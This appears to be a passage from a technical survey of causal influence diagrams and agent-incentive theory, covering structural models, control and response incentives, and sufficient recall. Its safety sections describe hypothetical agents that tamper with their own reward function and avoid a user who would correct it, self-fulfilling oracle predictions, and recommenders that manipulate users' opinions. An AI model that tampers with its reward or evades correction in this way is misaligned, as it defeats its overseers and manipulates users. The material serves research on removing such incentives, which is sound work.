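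The optimal policy in such a diagram is a learning procedure, because each choice depends on everything the agent has seen so far. The definition can therefore describe a learning system without adding anything specific to learning. The agent still needs a correct prior over Θ and a correct account of how Θ affects the environment.

### Clauses that later changed or met objections

The order on the decision nodes has no effect when there is only one decision, and the 2019 paper proves its results only for that case. Everitt and colleagues planned a second part on several decisions and several agents, with agents that remember what they knew earlier. There, the order would determine which of two decisions comes first when no path of arrows connects them. Their 2021 definition omits the order.

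The 2019 definition allows a utility node to have children, although the 2021 version forbids it. Such children are useful for modeling agents that learn from reward. If an agent does not know which states its designers reward, each reward it receives is evidence, and the natural way to represent this is an information link from the reward to the next decision. Everitt and Hutter draw such links in their diagram of an unknown Markov decision process.

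Utility nodes can also be random, because P in a CID model gives them a probability distribution as it does for chance nodes, whereas in older influence diagrams the parents of a utility node fix its value exactly. If fitness is 1 with probability 0.9 when the intake suits the activity and 0.1 when it does not, the best policy still follows the step count, and its value becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

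Replacing this random fitness with its average, 0.9 or 0.1, would not change the value of any policy if utility nodes cannot have children. But if they can, a later decision might observe the fitness, and the replacement would then reveal more about the intake. A fitness of 1 is only strong evidence that the intake was right, while a fitness of 0.9 would make it certain.

A more recent objection to utility nodes, from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), is that the variables in the graph make up a utility and do not cause it. The paper therefore defines a utility as a function of those variables instead of a node. Two utility nodes would be connected logically, whereas causal models assume that each variable's mechanism can change independently of the others.

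The objection is convincing when the utility is only a score that an analyst assigns to outcomes, since nobody can intervene on the score without changing the outcomes or the scoring rule. It has less force when the reward is a physical signal, because a computer program calculates the signal and someone can alter the program. The 2019 work on reward tampering is about this possibility.

### Safety frameworks and reward tampering

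Everitt, Kumar and colleagues used the definition to compare proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The proposals came from different research groups and used different concepts, but drawing them all as causal influence diagrams let the researchers compare them arrow by arrow.

For example, a system that answers questions may receive a reward for correct predictions. If nobody acts on its answers, the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. If people act on them, the diagram needs that arrow, which creates a path from the answer through the world to the reward. The system could then earn its reward with a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors.

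One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, decides at random whether people will read an answer or the system will receive a reward for it. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so the diagram has no arrows into the reward. When the system can earn a reward, nobody reads the answer, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world. In both cases, the path from the answer through the world to the reward is incomplete.

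Both of the 2019 application papers also draw a Markov decision process in which the agent can change its own reward function. With three time steps, the diagram has these nodes:

- S₁, S₂ and S₃ are chance nodes for the state of the environment. Each state after the first depends on the previous state and action.
- A₁ and A₂ are decision nodes for the agent's actions. An information link from the current state enters each of them.
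- Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ are chance nodes for the reward function in force at each step. Each one after the first depends on the previous reward function and on what the agent did.
- R₁, R₂ and R₃ are utility nodes. Each reward depends on the current state and the current reward function.

Everitt and Hutter add a node for the designers' intended reward function. This node influences the later reward functions because a user can correct mistakes in the current one.

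A simple grid world illustrates the diagram. An agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area, where the designers want diamonds but no rocks. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward for each diamond and each rock. The agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular tile. The settings initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds, but they switch to the intended values if the agent visits the user.

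Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. Under the initial settings, the best arrangement has both rocks in the goal area and gives a reward of 2 per time step. If the agent flips the diamond setting to +1 and pushes in all three objects, the reward rises to 3. Under the settings the designers intended, having all three objects in the goal area would give −1.

In the diagram, two paths lead from the first action to the next reward. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents earning reward by moving objects, and A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents earning it by changing the settings. The agent can influence the nodes downstream of a decision and may have a reason to influence the nodes upstream of a utility, so a node on a path from a decision to a utility meets both conditions. This reasoning uses only the model's graph, and it works only if the arrows are causal.

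Everitt and Hutter describe each solution as a change to the diagram that removes the problematic path. In one solution, the agent evaluates all future states with its current reward function. The arrows into R₂ and R₃ then come from Θ₁, which no action can affect, so the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ disappears.

But the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force then. An agent that takes this into account still has a reason to influence Θ₂, through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. In the grid world, it avoids the user so that nobody corrects its settings, and it keeps collecting rocks. If the agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, this path disappears too. It then has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

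Each missing arrow is an assumption that readers can question. For instance, the solutions require that no arrow runs from the reward function to the state of the environment. That assumption fails if others can inspect the agent's reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and Hutter say that such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

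The diagram's usefulness also depends on how the modeller divides the environment into nodes. A standard Markov decision process has one node for the whole state, including the settings on the grid. Both paths then become A₁ → S₂ → R₂, so the diagram doesn't distinguish tampering from honest work. Everitt and Hutter accept that nobody can identify reward tampering in such a process. The modeller first has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function. The modeller must therefore already suspect tampering before the diagram can help trace what that suspicion implies.

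### Limits the authors named

The method assumes that agents are perfectly rational, which Everitt and colleagues say is almost always unrealistic. They defend the assumption as a description of what systems tend towards as they become more intelligent. The method is a weaker guide to systems that make systematic mistakes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add that the diagrams reveal little about adversarial inputs, which exploit a system's flaws, or about a system that stops behaving like an agent after it modifies itself or breaks down.

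The analyst also has to know the graph. The 2019 paper offers no systematic procedure for finding it and suggests repeating the analysis for several plausible graphs when the structure is uncertain. A graph also can't easily represent a structure that changes with events. In the oil prospector's problem, a seismic test has a result only if the prospector pays for it. A decision tree can omit the result from the branch without a test, but an influence diagram must always include a node for it, with an extra value for "no result". Everitt and colleagues consider trees more flexible for such problems, though less compact.

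An agent's incentives depend on its beliefs as well as on how the world works, but a causal influence diagram doesn't separately represent mistaken beliefs. Everitt and Hutter usually use one diagram for both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn the general structure of its environment. For other cases, Everitt and colleagues point to networks of influence diagrams, a 2008 extension with nodes for agents' beliefs.

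The definition also assumes causal decision theory, according to which an agent should judge an action by its effects. No information flows backwards from a decision to the nodes before it. Analyzing an agent that treated its own choice as evidence about its past, such as how its developers trained it, would require a different theory of incentives.

Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent acts through well-defined channels and that time passes in fixed steps. An agent might not fit these assumptions if it could copy itself to other machines, or if it could speed up the steps while rewards were high and slow them down while rewards were low.

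## The structural version of 2020 and 2021

A flaw in the incentive definitions that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019 is that an agent can have an incentive to control something it cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a chess program. Under the 2019 definitions, an agent has an "intervention incentive" for a variable if it could obtain more utility by setting that variable at will. A chess program therefore has an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move can bring it about. Observation incentives have the same flaw. A pilot would benefit from observing the plane's altitude, so the incentive exists even if the altitude sensors have permanently failed.

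Carey and colleagues wanted to find the incentives that shape an agent's actual choices. Their main example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect the test results. Attendance also depends on how many students are ill. A lecturer with magical powers would gain from curing them, but a real lecturer's decision can change attendance without affecting illness.

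The lecturer therefore has reason to control a variable only if the decision influences the variable and the variable influences utility. The analyst also needs to know how the decision affects utility through that variable, because the decision might change the variable only in cases where the variable makes no difference to utility.

### The effect of a decision through one variable

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests without manipulating the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable. A small version of the problem has three variables: D, the choice of posts, either apolitical (0) or political (1); O, the user's opinion after seeing them; and U, the number of clicks. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U.

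Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opinion matches the posts with probability 0.8. The user clicks once if they match and otherwise not at all. If the system shows apolitical posts, the expected number of clicks is 0.8.

To find out how much of this depends on the system's influence on opinion, imagine that the user sees apolitical posts but holds the opinion that political posts would have produced:

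| User's reaction | Probability | Opinion after apolitical posts | Clicks | Opinion after political posts | Clicks on apolitical posts with that opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the posts | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes against them | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expected number of clicks falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the system really showed political posts, the expected number would be 0.8 again, because the posts would change along with the opinion.

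In symbols, O_d is the opinion under do(D = d), and ε stands for the values of all the exogenous variables, which together describe a single case. The number of clicks in the imagined situation is

U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε), where o = O_d(ε)

This is a nested counterfactual, because one intervention sets the opinion to a value that results from another intervention. The posts keep their actual value, and only the opinion changes.

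In this small diagram, conditional probabilities are enough to calculate the result. After political posts, the opinion is 0 with probability 0.2, and a user with that opinion clicks on apolitical posts. But this method doesn't work in general. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that experiments cannot measure the effect of an action along chosen paths if the action changes a variable that influences the outcome both along those paths and outside them.

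The user's mood could be such a variable. Suppose that the posts can affect mood, that the opinion simply follows the mood, and that the user clicks if the opinion fits the mood. Here are two models of this situation:

- In the first, half of the users are cheerful and half are anxious, whatever they see.
- In the second, half of the users are anxious only after political posts, and the other half only after apolitical posts.

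In both models, a user is anxious with probability 0.5 after either kind of post, and always clicks. The models have the same probability tables and give the same results under every intervention. Suppose the system shows apolitical posts, but each user is given the opinion that political posts would have produced. Everyone still clicks in the first model. In the second, nobody clicks, because every opinion is the opposite of the one that fits the user's mood. A diagram with only conditional probabilities, as in the 2019 definition, cannot distinguish these models.

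### The four parts of the model

Carey and colleagues therefore replaced the probability tables with structural functions, as Dawid had done in his functional diagrams. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), is a tuple ⟨G, ℰ, F, P⟩. In the 2021 version its parts are:

- G is a causal influence diagram with nodes V. Each variable still has finitely many possible values, but utility nodes can no longer have children.
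- ℰ contains one exogenous variable ℰ_V for each node V, including the decisions. These variables also have finitely many values.
- F contains a function f_V for every node except the decisions. It calculates the value of V from the values of its parents and of ℰ_V.
- P is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

In the recommendation example, ℰ_O determines whether the user goes against the posts. It is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The function f_O returns d when ℰ_O is 0 and 1 − d when ℰ_O is 1. The function f_U returns 1 if the opinion matches the posts and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of ℰ_U. There is no f_D because the system has yet to choose its posts.

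The agent fills this gap with a policy. For a single decision, a policy is a function

π : dom(Pa_D ∪ {ℰ_D}) → dom(D)

where "dom" means the set of possible values. The policy takes the decision context and the exogenous input ℰ_D and returns one of the options. ℰ_D works like a private coin that the agent can toss if it wants to choose at random.

A policy has exactly the form of a structural function, so adding it to F supplies the one that was missing. The result is an ordinary structural causal model:

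M_π = ⟨ℰ, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩

If the system always shows apolitical posts, for example, then in M_π the decision is always 0, the opinion equals ℰ_O, and the number of clicks is 1 − ℰ_O. Pearl's rules for interventions and counterfactuals already apply to M_π, so Everitt and colleagues don't need new ones.

### Why the clauses are there

Limiting variables to finitely many values keeps the mathematics simple. Every expected utility is a finite sum, and there are only finitely many policies, so an optimal policy must exist. The limit still allows any probability table for a variable with finitely many values, because an exogenous variable can have one value for each way a node could respond to its parents, like the mechanism in Howard canonical form.

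The limit restricts how an agent can randomise. If ℰ_D is a fair coin, the system can show political posts with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, but not 1/3. Carey (2024) says in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that an agent should ideally be able to use any random policy. That would require a continuous ℰ_D and more advanced mathematics, which he leaves to future work. The restriction doesn't lower the best achievable expected utility for a single decision, because randomising never raises it, but it can matter in games.

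Because the exogenous variables are independent, the modeller must draw any hidden common cause as a node. For example, suppose a fifth of the users are contrarians, who form the opposite opinion to the posts and click on posts they disagree with. The other users adopt the opinion in the posts and click on posts they agree with. Every user then clicks, no matter which posts the system shows.

A modeller who omits this trait sees users click for every combination of posts and opinion, and concludes that opinion makes no difference. In that model, users would still click once each if they were given the opinion that the other posts would have produced. In fact, nobody would click, because ordinary users would now disagree with the posts and contrarians would agree with them. The correct diagram has a chance node for the trait, with arrows to opinion and clicks.

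Carey describes the ban on children of utility nodes as a convention. It does little to limit what can be modelled. When something in the environment depends on a reward, the modeller can represent the reward signal by a chance node, which may have children, and add a utility node that copies its value. The extra node also separates the physical signal, which someone could tamper with, from the quantity the agent maximises.

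### Instrumental control incentives

With M_π in place, Carey and colleagues could define an incentive that depends on what the agent can influence. Let 𝒰 be the sum of the utility nodes. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision context pa_D with positive probability and an alternative option d such that

E_π*[𝒰_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[𝒰 | pa_D]

The left-hand side is the utility the agent would expect in that context if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen d. The right-hand side is the utility it actually expects. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues renamed this an instrumental control incentive and defined it for a particular decision context.

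The recommendation system has such an incentive on opinion. Apolitical and political posts both give 0.8 expected clicks, so every policy is optimal. The comparison gives 0.2 with d = 1 if the system shows apolitical posts, and with d = 0 if it shows political posts. No single d works for both policies, so the definition must let d depend on the policy, as the 2020 wording does. The 2021 formula leaves this implicit.

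An analyst can tell from the graph alone whether this incentive is possible. Some model with the graph has an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the chess example, no path runs from the program's moves to an immediate resignation, so the incentive disappears.

Everitt and colleagues also draw a fuller recommendation diagram, which includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. Either variable could have positive value of control, because an agent that could set it might earn more clicks, but neither has an instrumental control incentive, because the system chooses posts too late to affect them. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to utility.

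Because the definition uses a ≠ sign, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its influence on that variable lowers its utility. Suppose that political posts earn two clicks directly but lose one by changing the user's opinion, while apolitical posts earn none. The best policy is to show political posts, for a total of one click. If the system still showed political posts but the user's opinion were what apolitical posts would have produced, the total would be two. The totals differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The word "instrumental" suggests that the agent uses the variable as a means to utility, which it doesn't do in this case.

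Carey later defined a stricter notion, "subtractive intent", that excludes this case. It compares the optimal policy with a worse one. The agent intends to influence a variable if fixing that variable at its value under the worse policy would make the optimal policy do no better than the worse one. For several variables, the definition uses the smallest set with this effect. Here, the optimal policy would earn two clicks without its influence on opinion, and the worse policy earns none, so the system has no subtractive intent to influence opinion.

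### Response incentives

The second new incentive is about what an agent reacts to. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision in at least one case:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and ε

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. The definition compares decisions in the same case ε, so it requires a structural function for each variable between X and the decision, which Howard canonical form lacks.

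The lecturer example shows how this incentive differs from the previous one. The number of graduate students affects attendance, and the lecturer knows it in advance, so it can have a response incentive. Illness would be useful to know about, but the lecturer cannot learn of it in time. Reviews of the lecturer's recent paper are known in advance but irrelevant to the test. The altitude in the pilot example is like illness, because with broken sensors no path leads from it to the pilot's decision.

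To check for response incentives in a graph, an analyst first uses d-separation to find the information links that cannot help the agent, and removes them. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path from X to the decision remains.

Everitt and colleagues' model of university applicants' grades shows how this differs from the value of information. Its inputs are each student's high school, which race influences, and gender, which doesn't help to predict the grade.

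| What the model observes | Could race be worth observing? | Could there be a response incentive on race? |
|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | No | Yes |
| Gender only | Yes | No |

In the first row, knowing a student's race adds nothing, because race affects the grade only through the school. But changing the student's race could change the school and therefore the prediction. In the second row, knowing race would be useful, but the model has no input through which it could respond to race.

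This result applies directly to fairness research. A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing an applicant's race would not change the probabilities of its predictions, given the applicant's actual race and everything the predictor observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal predictor violates this condition. The definition does not settle whether race's influence on a prediction is objectionable. Carey and colleagues note that some people would accept race influencing a prediction through a reasonable input, such as a home address used to predict accident risk.

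### Removing the incentive from the recommendation system

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommendation system's objective from actual clicks to the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This change removes the path from posts through influenced opinions to utility, and with it the instrumental control incentive on opinion. The system still has such an incentive on the predicted clicks, so it would still look for posts the user likes.

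Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that this solution can fail, and give the example of a mobile game. The game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who uses an expensive weapon, and the player then buys the same weapon. To prevent this, designers could reward the matching system only for the purchases the player would make with their original ranking of the weapons.

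Suppose a longsword and an expensive mace are equally good, and the player knows this. After losing to a mace, the player ranks maces higher and also begins to learn how to use one. After losing to a longsword, the player keeps the original ranking but learns about swords. The system's data include no players who have learned about maces but kept the original ranking. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well. Players may buy the mace because they rank it higher or because they know how to use it. A system that learns the second explanation will predict that the player would buy the mace even with the original ranking, so it will keep choosing opponents with maces.

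The example also shows how much a SCIM assumes. Each structural function gives a value for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur, and nested counterfactuals often depend on those combinations. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, one of the paper's authors agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect. The authors had added "instrumental" to the name to make this distinction clear. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than the reply suggested, because such an agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

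### How the definition changed between papers

Later papers kept the structural functions but changed other clauses.

| Paper | Types of node | Can utility nodes have children? | What the model specifies | Form of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Chance, decision, utility | Yes | A conditional distribution for each non-decision node | Probabilities of the options in each decision context |
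| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | Structure, decision, utility | No | A function for each non-decision node and independent exogenous variables | A function of the decision context and an exogenous input |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Structure, decision, utility | No | As in 2020 | As in 2020 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2022 | Structure, action, utility | Yes, in their main diagram | As in 2020 | A function of the decision context only |
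| Carey, 2024 | Structural, decision, utility | No | As in 2020, plus a list of what each decision observes | A function of the observations and an exogenous input |

The 2020 and 2021 versions are nearly identical, but their formulas for F differ. The 2020 formula includes a function for every node, although the accompanying text mentions only structure and utility nodes. The 2021 formula explicitly excludes decision nodes.

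Farquhar and colleagues present their definition as a restatement of the 2021 one, but they omit the ban on children of utility nodes. Their main diagram is a Markov decision process in which the agent observes each reward before its next action, so information links run from utility nodes to later decisions. They also omit the policy's exogenous input, which makes every policy deterministic.

The largest change is in the chapter of Carey's thesis that extends the 2021 paper. The chapter is titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which is now also the title of the 2020 preprint. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues started from a graph, assumed that its arrows were causal, and added functions that fit it. Carey starts from a structural causal model, removes the functions of the decision variables, marks some others as utilities, and lists the observations available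 at each decision. The model is a tuple ⟨ℰ, V, F, P, U, O⟩, where U is the set of utility variables and O is the list of observations.

The model determines the causal influence diagram. Each non-decision node has an arrow from every variable its function depends on, and each decision has an arrow from everything the agent observes when making it. The arrows are causal by construction, so no separate assumption of causality is needed.

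Carey also extends the incentives to sets of variables and uses soft interventions to define response incentives. Using soft interventions doesn't change which incentives exist, because in any single case a soft intervention gives each variable one particular value, which a hard intervention could also have set.

A new concept, the impact incentive, covers side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the variable's average distance from its value under a baseline policy chosen by the analyst exceeds a chosen threshold. The graph allows an impact incentive whenever the decision can influence both the variable and some utility node, even along separate paths.

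The redesigned recommendation system can have an impact incentive on opinion. Suppose the user originally favours political posts, and the system earns 1 if its posts match this preference and 0 if they don't. The optimal policy shows political posts. Compared with a baseline of apolitical posts, this changes the opinion of every user, whether they follow the posts or go against them. The system gains nothing from these changes, so it has no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

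### Limits of the structural version

The analyst still has to know the causal structure, and Everitt and colleagues say that their results don't give the strength of an incentive. The recommendation example shows how much the strength can vary within one diagram. If users go against the posts with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the system expects 0.6 clicks, or 0.4 if users held the opinion that the other posts would have produced. The difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. At a probability of 0.5, both figures are 0.5 and the incentive disappears, although the posts still affect every user's opinion. An analyst can calculate these differences from the functions, but not from the graph.

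The functions are hard to obtain. An instrumental control incentive combines the user's actual situation with an opinion from a situation that didn't happen. Carey reports that such "cross-world" quantities have been criticized because determining them requires assumptions that no experiment could test. One such assumption is that the exogenous variables are independent. This is enough to determine the answer in the three-variable diagram but not in the example with moods.

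The results also depend on what the analyst regards as the agent. Carey gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano of a system that learns to predict the reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the whole system is the agent and its utility is the actual reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the environment to the reward, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that selects the action, its utility is the predicted reward, which depends only on the current state and the action. The incentive on the next state then disappears, even though the program and its effects on the environment are the same.

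## Several decisions and the condition of sufficient recall

The main incentive theorems from 2019 to 2021 cover diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues consider this enough for supervised learning, and even for reinforcement learning if the analyst treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision. They also mention that an analyst can reduce several decisions to one by filling in the rules for the later decisions, so that the later decisions become part of the environment. But the analyst must know those rules, and the best rule for a later decision can depend on the rule for an earlier one.

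### Two decisions that cannot see each other

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, each without seeing the other. Each decision is 0 or 1. The utility is 2 if both are 1, 1 if both are 0, and 0 if they differ.

If both rules choose 0, the agent gets a utility of 1. Changing only D₁ or only D₂ lowers the utility to 0, so an analyst who tries to improve one rule at a time would stop here, even though choosing 1 at both decisions gives 2.

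Random choices add another place to get stuck. If the agent chooses 1 with probability p at D₁ and q at D₂, its expected utility is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When q is 1/3, this equals 2/3 whatever p is, and the same is true with p and q swapped. If both probabilities are 1/3, changing only one rule makes no difference, but the agent does worse than if it always chose 0.

The optimal policy is still well defined, but finding it may require comparing every combination of rules. Suppose there are ten decisions, each with two options and three yes-or-no observations. The observations give each decision eight possible contexts, and a deterministic rule picks an option for each context. There are therefore 256 possible rules for each decision and about 10²⁴ combinations across all ten. If the analyst could choose the rules one at a time, they would need to compare only 2,560 candidates.

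### Strategic relevance

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) showed how to read from a graph which decision rules depend on which others. Their diagrams have several agents, but the method also works for a single agent with several decisions. A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if changing only the rule for D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal. In the example, choosing 0 at D₁ is optimal if D₂ is always 0 but not if D₂ is always 1, so D₁ relies on D₂. D₂ also relies on D₁.

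The graphical test for this is called s-reachability:

1. Add a new parent Π′ to D′, which stands for the rule at D′.
2. Treat D and all its parents as known.
3. Check whether any path from Π′ to a utility node downstream of D is open. With several agents, only the utility nodes of the agent who makes decision D count.

D relies on D′ in at least one model with this graph if and only if a path is open.

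The results go into a relevance graph, which has one node for each decision rule. An arrow from Π′ to Π means that the agent may need to know the rule at D′ to choose the rule at D. (Koller and Milch's 2001 paper draws these arrows the other way round.)

In the example, the path Π₂ → D₂ → U is open when only D₁ is known, and Π₁ → D₁ → U is open when only D₂ is known. The relevance graph therefore has arrows in both directions between Π₁ and Π₂, which form a cycle.

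Adding the information link D₁ → D₂ lets the agent see its first choice when it makes the second. We test whether D₂ relies on D₁ by treating both decisions as known. Every path from Π₁ to U goes through D₁, and knowing D₁ blocks it, so D₂ does not rely on D₁. D₁ still relies on D₂, so the relevance graph has a single arrow, Π₂ → Π₁, and no cycle.

The agent can now solve the problem backwards. At D₂, its best choice is to repeat its choice at D₁, whatever rule produced that choice. Choosing 0 at D₁ therefore leads to a utility of 1 and choosing 1 leads to 2, so the agent chooses 1 both times.

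Even with the link, someone who improves one rule at a time from a bad starting point can fail to find the best pair of rules. Suppose D₁ is always 0 and D₂ is 0 whatever the agent sees. Changing D₁ alone gives a utility of 0, and changing the response to D₁ = 1 has no effect because that context never occurs. Koller and Milch state a lemma that, for an agent who remembers everything, rules that are each optimal given the others are also optimal together. This pair is an exception because the lemma holds only if each rule is optimal in every decision context, including contexts that the other rules never produce. Hammond and colleagues use a version of strategic relevance with an extra clause for contexts of probability zero. Koller and Milch's algorithm avoids the problem by starting from rules that give every option a positive probability.

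Even if a relevance graph has cycles, an algorithm can solve the problem in stages, choosing together only the rules within each cycle. Koller and Milch tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road decide what to build. Each owner sees what the neighbours to the north have built but not what the owner across the road will build, so only the pairs facing each other form cycles. With 34 owners, a full game tree would have 3⁶⁸ end points. The staged method found a solution in about an hour and 21 minutes.

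### Perfect recall and sufficient recall

Perfect recall is the "no forgetting" condition of ordinary influence diagrams with all the links drawn in. If Dⱼ comes before Dₖ, the parents of Dₖ include Dⱼ and all its parents:

Pa(Dⱼ) ∪ {Dⱼ} ⊆ Pa(Dₖ)

With perfect recall, a later decision never relies on an earlier one. Any path from the earlier rule Πⱼ must first enter Dⱼ. If it then follows an arrow out of Dⱼ, it is blocked because Dⱼ is known. If it goes back to a parent of Dⱼ, it is blocked there because that parent also has an arrow to the later decision. All arrows in the relevance graph therefore run from later rules to earlier ones, so the graph has no cycles.

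In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, a manuscript from 2002, Milch and Koller (2008) define an agent as having sufficient recall if the relevance graph of its own decision rules has no cycle.

Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect recall. In the graph X → A → B, for example, the agent observes X before decision A, and sees A but not X before decision B. Utility depends on A and B. The agent lacks perfect recall because it has forgotten X by the time it reaches B. The test for whether B relies on A treats A and B as known. Knowing A blocks the path from Π_A through A to utility. It also opens the collider Π_A → A ← X, but that path stops at X. B therefore doesn't rely on A, and the agent has sufficient recall.

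Now let X affect utility as well. The path Π_A → A ← X → U is open, so B relies on A. A still relies on B, and the cycle is back. Suppose, for instance, that X is a fair coin and utility is 1 if B equals X and 0 otherwise. What A reveals about X then depends on the rule for A:

| Rule for A | B copies A | B does the opposite of A | B is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do the opposite of X | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
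| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can use either of two codes, as long as both decisions use the same one. If both rules always choose 0, changing only one of them gains nothing. Koller and Milch give a card game with the same structure, in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. Seeing the bet isn't enough for the second player to decide, because what it implies about the card depends on which cards the first player bets on.

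Milch and Koller needed sufficient recall to justify deleting information links. Their example is a film star who wants to avoid a robot fan at dinner. The star must choose between two restaurants tonight and again in a week, and will have forgotten the first choice by then. Going to the same restaurant twice brings a small benefit. The star also knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, but the robot does not.

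If an analyst deletes the links from the sponsorship to both of the star's decisions, restoring either link alone gains nothing. Restoring both helps, because the star can then always go to the sponsor's restaurant, which is consistent and still unpredictable for the robot. Milch and Koller prove that this cannot happen with sufficient recall. Under that condition, if no link is worth restoring at any single decision, any solution of the smaller diagram also solves the original one. Their proof works backwards through the relevance graph, choosing at each decision an optimal rule that ignores the deleted links. The graph must have no cycle, because otherwise there may be no decision to start from.

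### Soluble diagrams

Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson had reached the same condition in a different way, by studying limited memory influence diagrams, in which an agent knows only what the information links show. Their work dates from 1999 and appeared as a journal article in 2001. According to *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), these diagrams also drop the requirement that all decisions have a fixed order in time.

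*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013), a conference paper from 2000 that went online later, describes a pig breeder who sells each pig after four months. Once a month, a vet gives the pig an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records, so each decision depends only on the latest result. The breeder's diagram lacks sufficient recall because the treatments in the first and third months both affect the pig's final health, and no link connects the two decisions.

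Nilsson and Lauritzen call a decision extremal if its own value and observations d-separate the utility nodes downstream of it from all other decisions and their observations. They prove that an extremal decision has a rule that is optimal whatever the other rules are. An analyst can find this rule by assuming that the agent chooses uniformly at random at every other decision. This assumption also deals with contexts of probability zero, because the agent then tries every option.

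The analyst turns the solved decision into a chance node that follows this rule and looks for another extremal decision. If the analyst can repeat this until no decisions remain, the diagram is soluble. A diagram with perfect recall is always soluble, so recording every test and treatment would let the pig breeder solve the problem backwards.

Removing useless links from a soluble diagram also leaves it soluble. In one of Nilsson and Lauritzen's examples, which has four decisions, removing such links reduced the largest group of variables that a computer must handle together from six to four.

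### When an observation can be valuable

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, treat solubility and sufficient recall as the same condition. They use it to extend the test for the value of an observation from one decision to several.

The analyst applies the single-decision d-separation test to each information link, deletes the links that fail, and repeats the test until every remaining link passes, because one deletion can make another link fail. The theorem is that, in a soluble diagram, observing a chance node X has positive value for a decision D in some model exactly when the link X → D survives this process. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that the deleted links have no value, so the new result is that every surviving link from a chance node can have value.

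To prove this, van Merwijk and his co-authors had to build a model in which the observation matters, but a later decision can easily make the observation unnecessary. Suppose X is a random bit that the agent can see at both D and a later decision D′. If the utility is 1 when D′ equals X, the agent does not need to look at X when making D, because it can look later.

Their solution is to make the first choice control what the agent learns next. In a simplified version, a hidden string has two random bits, at positions 0 and 1. At D, the agent picks a position, and before D′ it sees the bit there. At D′, it names a position and states the bit there. It earns 1 if the stated bit is right and another 1 if the named position equals X.

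If the agent sees X at both decisions, it can pick position X and earn 2. Without the link X → D, it picks the right position only half the time. When it picks the wrong one, its best option is still to name position X and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. Its best expected utility without the link is therefore 1.75, so the link adds 0.25.

For longer chains of decisions, the proof combines many such tasks and works backwards from the last decision to show that an optimal agent must pass on what it sees at each decision. Solubility guarantees that the best rule at a later decision doesn't depend on the earlier rules. Without solubility, we would need to know what an optimal agent does at the earlier decisions to show what it must do at the last one.

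The theorem doesn't cover links from one decision to another. The link D₁ → D₂ in the first example passes the graphical test, because D₁ affects utility directly. But it has no value in any model with that graph, because the agent can fix the best choice for D₁ in advance and doesn't need to see it later. In the example, the link makes the best policy easier to find, but the best utility is 2 with or without it.

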